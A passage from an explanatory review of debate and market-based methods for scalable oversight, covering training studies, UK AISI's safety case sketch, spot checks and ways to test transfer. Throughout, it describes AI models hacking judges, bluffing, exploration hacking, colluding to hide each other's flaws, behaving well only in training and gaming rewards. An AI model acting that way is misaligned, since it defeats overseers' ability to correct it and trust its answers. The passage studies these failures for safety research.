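Kenton and colleagues partly accept this. They compare the critic to a defence lawyer who argues as hard as possible whatever the facts, and they care only about the proposer's first answer. But the proposer and the critic are the same model, so the training that improves its answers also teaches it to bluff.

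### Why the two training studies sound so different

The smaller study emphasises that judge hacking got worse under debate, while the DeepMind study emphasises that debate reduced it. Much of the disagreement comes from the set-ups:

| | Smaller study | DeepMind study |
|---|---|---|
| Problems | Mostly within the model's ability from the start | More than a third beyond it at the start |
| Length of a critique | Up to 768 tokens, or over 500 words | 50 to 150 words |
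| Answers without a critic | Improved throughout | Improved, then got worse |
| Judge under debate | Rejected more and more correct answers | Stayed reliable for much longer |

The third row matters most. In the smaller study, the proposer on its own never became less accurate, so debate had no collapse to prevent. The only serious judge hacking came from the critic. In the DeepMind study, the proposer's judge hacking ruined the RLAIF run, and adding a critic stopped the hacking.

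The difference in the second row probably explains why the critics behaved differently in the two studies, since the DeepMind team's critics behaved like those in the smaller study when they were allowed to write freely. The DeepMind team also had a better judge. In the main debate runs, this judge worked through the solution and the critique step by step, which Elasky and colleagues think is one of two conditions a judge must meet for a critic to help.

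Accuracy kept rising in the smaller study even while the critic hacked the judge, but it collapsed in DeepMind's runs without word limits. One possible reason is that the smaller study's critic never won completely, so correct answers kept earning slightly more reward than incorrect ones. Another is that the smaller study's model could already solve most of the problems. Kenton and colleagues think this led the researchers to limit how long the model could reason, which would have left it with easy improvements to make. Longer training on harder problems with the same long critiques would show whether the gains last.

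### No such experiment for market making

There seems to be no comparable training experiment for market making. Neither Gho and colleagues nor Holmes trained any models. Qiu and colleagues trained a model with peer prediction, a different market-based method, but the training hardly changed the accuracy of an ordinary model.

The debate results do not carry over directly to market making, because it uses the judge's opinion differently. Suppose the judge ends up giving correct answers a probability of 0.4 and wrong ones 0.1. A proposer in a debate still does better by giving a correct answer. A market-making predictor learns to forecast 0.4 for a correct answer, which implies that the answer is probably wrong. A developer could still choose the answer with the highest forecast, but could not treat that forecast as the probability that the answer is correct.

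Hubinger's adversary earns its reward for moving the forecast in either direction, so it has less incentive than these critics to attack every correct answer. Without a training run, nobody knows whether that would stop it from exploiting the judge in other ways.

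## Would honesty learned in training hold in use?

Even if the reward in debate always favoured the truth, a developer would still need evidence that training had found the best way to play and that the model would keep giving true answers in use. In a 2025 safety case sketch, UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, set out what the developer would have to show. A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe in a particular use.

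### Four claims and their support

The imagined system does research for an AI company. It works in an offline data centre for about 12 hours at a time, doing what would take a person one to two weeks, and sends back something like a research paper. The company then resets the data centre. Every answer and action goes through a debate, and the company keeps retraining the model on the verdicts. UK AISI leaves out questions that involve value judgments, and it calls a system honest if its answers are correct.

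| Claim | What it requires | Support |
|---|---|---|
| Training has taught the model to play well | Models of a feasible size can play the best strategies | Theorem |
| | The models have stopped improving | Measurement during training |
| | They have stopped at the best strategies and not at worse ones | Mostly hope |
| Best play gives mostly correct answers | One debate gives nearly the same answer as exploring every possible argument | Theorem |
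| | Exploring every argument would lead human judges to the truth | Theoretical arguments and trial debates |
| | Small errors along the way do not change the answer | Hope |
| The error rate stays low in use | Retraining keeps up with new kinds of question | Argument, plus checks that the retraining works |
| The remaining errors cannot do serious harm | Serious harm takes many bad actions | Expert judgment about possible attacks |

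The theorems, which are for prover-estimator debate, came out after the sketch and have the limits described earlier. Nobody can compare the model's answers with the truth, so UK AISI compares them with those of a full debate that follows every argument and counterargument. Irving, a co-author, therefore divides the problem into two questions, whether the full debate would be safe even with small errors in it and whether training produces a model that matches it.

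There is little evidence that training reaches the best strategies. Algorithms can find them quickly in games small enough to write out as a table, but a language model's game is far larger. UK AISI believes the main danger is that a model will deliberately avoid some strategies, but it calls this "mostly a hunch" and lists no evidence for it.

### Why single errors have to be cheap

The sketch covers only low-stakes settings, where a few bad decisions do little damage before retraining corrects the model. Let ρ be the most that one decision can cost, *k* the number of decisions between retrainings, and *T* the total number of decisions. With a perfect reward, the total loss compared with an ideal system grows no faster than

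ρ*k*√*T*.

Ignoring constant factors, the total loss over a million decisions could reach 10,000ρ if the model is retrained after every ten, an average of 1% of ρ per decision. If it is retrained after every thousand, the limit is a million ρ, the same as if every decision went as badly as possible. If the reward leaves a share ε of answers wrong, the limit rises by ρε*T*. A low average loss is acceptable if the worst decision would waste a day of computing, but not if it would be a disaster.

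UK AISI also argues that a model with a low error rate cannot take enough bad actions in one run to sabotage a research paper. Suppose the model takes 1,000 actions per run, 1% of them bad on average, and sabotage needs 50 bad ones. If the errors are independent, 50 in one run is practically impossible. But the average would also be 1% if one run in five had 50 bad actions and the rest had none. UK AISI's research agenda lists such correlated errors among the problems that alignment methods must address. In the comments on the forum version of the sketch, one of its authors agreed that the low-stakes claim was the weakest of the four, partly because the company's precautions might not hold.

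### Strategies that training never tries

Reinforcement learning strengthens only what a model tries. If a model makes a certain honest argument once in a million attempts and training lasts 100,000 attempts, there is a 90% chance that the argument never earns a reward.

This can happen without the model intending it. *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, a June 2026 study, describes language models that learned to exploit the reward in small grid-based games and never found the intended behaviour. In the study, telling the models to explore delayed the problem but did not prevent it. A bonus for varied choices made no difference, except in one game where the model was already doing well.

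A model could also avoid a strategy so that training does not reinforce it, which UK AISI calls exploration hacking. The remedy would be an exploration guarantee, meaning evidence that no untried strategy would have earned much more reward. UK AISI does not know how to get one but lists some ideas. Developers could freeze Alice and keep training Bob against her. If her reward hardly fell, she had probably been playing close to her best, though this assumes that Bob was not holding back too. They could also sample many answers from a trusted model and keep the best one, to estimate the minimum the trained model should have achieved.

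The levelling-off that Kenton and colleagues saw in their debaters is evidence that training had settled, but it could have settled on mediocre strategies.

A commenter on UK AISI's forum post doubted that a complete guarantee would be any easier to get than an aligned model. If a model knows a long password that people can test but could never guess, no realistic amount of random exploration will produce it, so guaranteeing that the model would reveal it amounts to guaranteeing that the model wants to share what it knows. The commenter thought partial solutions for particular levels of ability were much more achievable, and also expected debaters to keep improving with more training, which would leave developers unsure when the debaters were good enough.

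### Debaters that protect each other

Alice's and Bob's rewards add up to a constant, so if Bob ignores a flaw he could have shown the judge, Alice gains what he loses. Two copies of a model would therefore have a reason to ignore each other's flaws only if they had a goal beyond the reward, such as keeping a shared behaviour from being trained away.

One of the sketch's authors, when asked about this, treated collusion as another failure to explore. By staying silent, Bob passes up a strategy that would earn more reward, so an exploration guarantee would rule out his silence too. The judge, a model that imitates human verdicts, could also collude. The author hopes it can be weak enough to make this unlikely, since it needs only human-level ability in a narrow field.

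In their post about the DeepMind study, Kenton and colleagues propose starting debate training while the model is still too well behaved to collude. Each later step of training should then make collusion less attractive. They do not expect debate to control a model that is already misaligned, because its copies could cooperate to fool the judge. Their approach therefore needs separate evidence that the model is not misaligned when debate training starts.

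### Answers given without an opponent

DeepMind's plan keeps only the proposer's first answer when the model is in use. Training is supposed to have made that answer good enough to survive criticism, and debating every answer would take a lot of compute. *VeRA* (2026) used debate to check finished answers to 58 problems, with up to 25 model calls per answer, compared with one for a single judge.

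The proposer writes its first answer before the critic responds. If the instructions are the same in training and use, it can tell only from the question whether a debate will follow, which should help the habit of answering well carry over. But questions in use will differ from those in training, and a model that could tell them apart might behave well only in training. To address this, UK AISI proposes continuing the debates and retraining during use. Kenton and colleagues suggest running occasional full debates as a check.

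The *VeRA* results suggest what such spot checks could do. Out of 137 wrong answers, debate accepted 3.0 on average, compared with 24.7 for a single judge. It also rejected fewer of the 58 correct answers, 21.0 compared with 27.7. Some of the improvement may come from the extra model calls rather than from the argument between the models.

Suppose a developer runs such a debate on a random 1% of answers, which adds at most a quarter of a call per answer. The debates catch 98% of the wrong answers they examine, so any particular wrong answer has about a 1% chance of being found. If the model gives 300 wrong answers, the chance of finding at least one is 95%. Spot checks can therefore reveal that a model tends to give wrong answers, even though they miss most of those answers.

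They also raise false alarms. If 95 of 100 checked answers are correct, the same error rates would mean flagging about 34 correct answers and 5 wrong ones, and people would have to investigate all 39.

Where one bad action could be a disaster, retraining the system afterwards is too late. UK AISI suggests generating several possible actions and debating them before the system takes one. It expects this to reduce the risk but not eliminate it.

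### Judges on unfamiliar questions

Random mistakes by judges should average out over a long training run, but systematic ones will not. UK AISI expects good human input to be one of the hardest parts of the case. The proposal in *dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, described earlier, tolerates wrong answers from the judge on a small share ε of questions. The paper points out that such questions may be rare among those people normally ask but common among those that trained debaters steer towards.

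Measuring ε is also hard without an answer key. When asked how to choose it, the author suggested raising it until the system stops being useful and then lowering it a little, but admitted that this was not a great option. The resulting value measures how much error the method can tolerate rather than how much error the judges make.

A commenter on the forum version of the sketch worried that debates would ask judges new kinds of questions, which people need a long time to think about and often get wrong. Irving replied that debaters could at least argue that a question lies outside the range where human judgment is reliable, just as physicists knew the energies and distances at which they had tested Newton's laws even before they had a better theory. A system that respected such limits would have to decline some questions. The commenter doubted that anyone could identify the limits for philosophical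 questions as physicists can for Newton's laws.

### From mathematics to questions without an answer key

Debate training could transfer in two ways that are easy to confuse. A model trained by debate on mathematics might also answer questions about history or research more truthfully, or debate training might work when developers apply it directly to such questions, with no answer key to check the results. Kenton and colleagues are mainly interested in the second, and call it the most critical question their study leaves open.

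They think these tasks matter most because almost every task has a part that no program can score. A programmer wants code that others can maintain, but a test suite checks only whether the code runs correctly. A model rewarded for passing tests by any means may also learn that any method is acceptable if it gets the result, and apply that lesson elsewhere. People cannot read every record of an agent's work when a single attempt runs to millions of tokens, so the DeepMind team expects today's models to do much of the judging when their successors are trained.

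The team also gives two reasons why honesty learned in training might not hold in use. A false step in mathematics contradicts something definite, but in subjects where errors don't, a judge may find it much harder to tell sound reasoning from flattery or a plausible story. The team's judge and debaters also had similar designs and training data, whereas a person overseeing a much stronger system might fail in different ways.

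The mathematics experiment may have made debate look worse than it is, because the judge had to decide whether the final answer was right. Finding a faulty step did not settle this, since a bad argument can end in a correct answer, and the judge then had to solve the problem itself. On a task where the judge assesses the reasoning, finding the faulty step would be enough.

Other tasks require a judge to weigh evidence that overlaps. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, give the example of ten papers that all suggest an AI system is safe. Suppose each paper would miss a dangerous system half the time. If their errors are independent, all ten miss it about once in a thousand cases. If they instead all rely on one assumption that has a 10% chance of being false, and all fail when it is false, they miss it about 10% of the time. Bowkis and colleagues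 say that no existing debate protocol handles overlapping evidence satisfactorily.

### Judges who know less than the experts

One way to test transfer is to use expert judgment in place of an answer key. Bowman's group described this design, called sandwiching, in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (2022). People without the necessary expertise use the method under test to supervise a model, and experts assess the result only afterwards. *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight* (2026) applies the idea to users who lack the software expertise to specify what they want or check the result.

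This design can test judgments that no program can score, such as whether a medical summary leaves out something important, but only where experts agree. *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale* (2026) recommends testing whether experts apply their own standards consistently before using their labels to check an AI judge. Its target for the judge is an F1 score above 0.70, which it describes as moderate agreement. If a judge only just met this target, errors in its labels could easily hide a gain of a few points from debate.

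The non-experts may also know more than the test assumes. *Confirmation Bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026) reanalysed earlier experiments that had seemed to show that simple oversight methods work. It found that the human evaluators probably succeeded partly because they knew things the models didn't. Stronger models reduce that advantage, so a method that passes the test today could fail later. Sandwiching also cannot show how a method performs on questions that even the experts can't answer.

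Kenton and colleagues suggest replacing the experts with a stronger AI judge that is kept out of training. This is cheaper, but Liu and colleagues also kept a judge out of training, one much larger than the 8-billion-parameter model being trained. The model still fooled it by inventing a policy against writing essays.

### Planted errors

Researchers can also create an answer key by adding flaws to sound work. In *Tampered ML*, Ebadian, Alamdari and colleagues (2026) took experiment designs from published machine learning papers and had a model add one flaw to each, usually by changing about 2% of the text. An altered design might give one method more tuning than the method it is compared with. The test has 1,858 pairs of original and altered designs, and a model must pick the sounder design in both orders of presentation.

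Claude Opus 5 chose correctly in both orders for 77.9% of pairs, where guessing would give 25%. The older Claude Opus 4.6 chose correctly in about 66% of single presentations, but in both orders for only 43% of pairs. Models often chose a flawed design because it looked more specific, more open or more conventional. One model identified that a design leaked information it should have withheld, but still chose it because the design disclosed the leak. Human reviewers judged an estimated 86% of the pairs valid, so some of the apparent mistakes are errors in the answer key.

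The study tested models working alone, but researchers could use the pairs to test both kinds of transfer. They could train a model by debate on mathematics and see whether it chooses better designs. Or they could train it by debate on the pairs themselves, with the key hidden, and see whether its accuracy improves or it learns to exploit the judge.

Success would show that a model can recognise the kinds of flaw somebody thought to plant. Real oversight is harder, because a research plan may contain several flaws and there is no sound version to compare it with. Bowkis and colleagues also argue that training on approval concentrates a model's errors among those reviewers are least likely to catch. They suggest a tougher exercise in which one team has a model hide errors in a collection of papers and another team tries to find them.

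### Questions that resolve later

A third source of answers is research completed after a model's training data ends. Debaters could argue about what an experiment will find, and researchers could then compare the verdict with the published result. Bowkis and colleagues note that more such results are available for older models. They also propose forecasting sets of related events, which would show whether a model accounts for overlapping evidence.

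Here the question is real and nobody designed the error. But published results can be wrong, and questions that are answered within a year or two may be easier than the rest. As with other resolved forecasts, a model could also do well by predicting what people will publish rather than what is true.

### When the reward reaches only a number

A model trained on market rewards must pass the same tests and also explain its probabilities honestly. In Hubinger's scheme and in self-resolving markets, the reward depends only on the probability the model reports. If a predictor gives 0.7 for the Vermeer and the owner asks why, it could mention the restorer or invent a story about the signature, and its score would be the same. Peer prediction, as Qiu and colleagues used it, at least scores the whole written answer.

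Exploration is easier for the predictor than for a debater. If the judge will end at 0.7, moving the forecast from 0.2 to 0.3 already cuts the penalty from 1.19 to 0.95, so the predictor can approach 0.7 gradually. The adversary still has to find the arguments. If it never tries the argument about the restorer, the judge ends at 0.4 and the predictor learns to forecast 0.4.

Good forecasting may not carry over to other tasks either. Bowkis and colleagues consider training a model to predict the results of existing honesty tests, hoping it will learn to design a good one. The model could predict every result correctly even if none of those tests measured honesty.

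Researchers could use the tampered experiments to test whether a market-trained model that gives accurate probabilities also gives accurate explanations. They could ask it how likely each design is to support its conclusion, then ask for its reasons. Ebadian and colleagues ran a similar check on ordinary models in cases where the models had chosen the sound design in only one of the two orders. Another model compared each explanation with a hidden description of the flaw. Claude Opus 4.6 identified the flaw in 92.0% of these cases and the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 in 75.7%. For a market-trained model, a low figure would mean that the payments had improved its forecasts without making its explanations reliable. A high figure would be encouraging, but it would come from questions where researchers already knew the right explanation.
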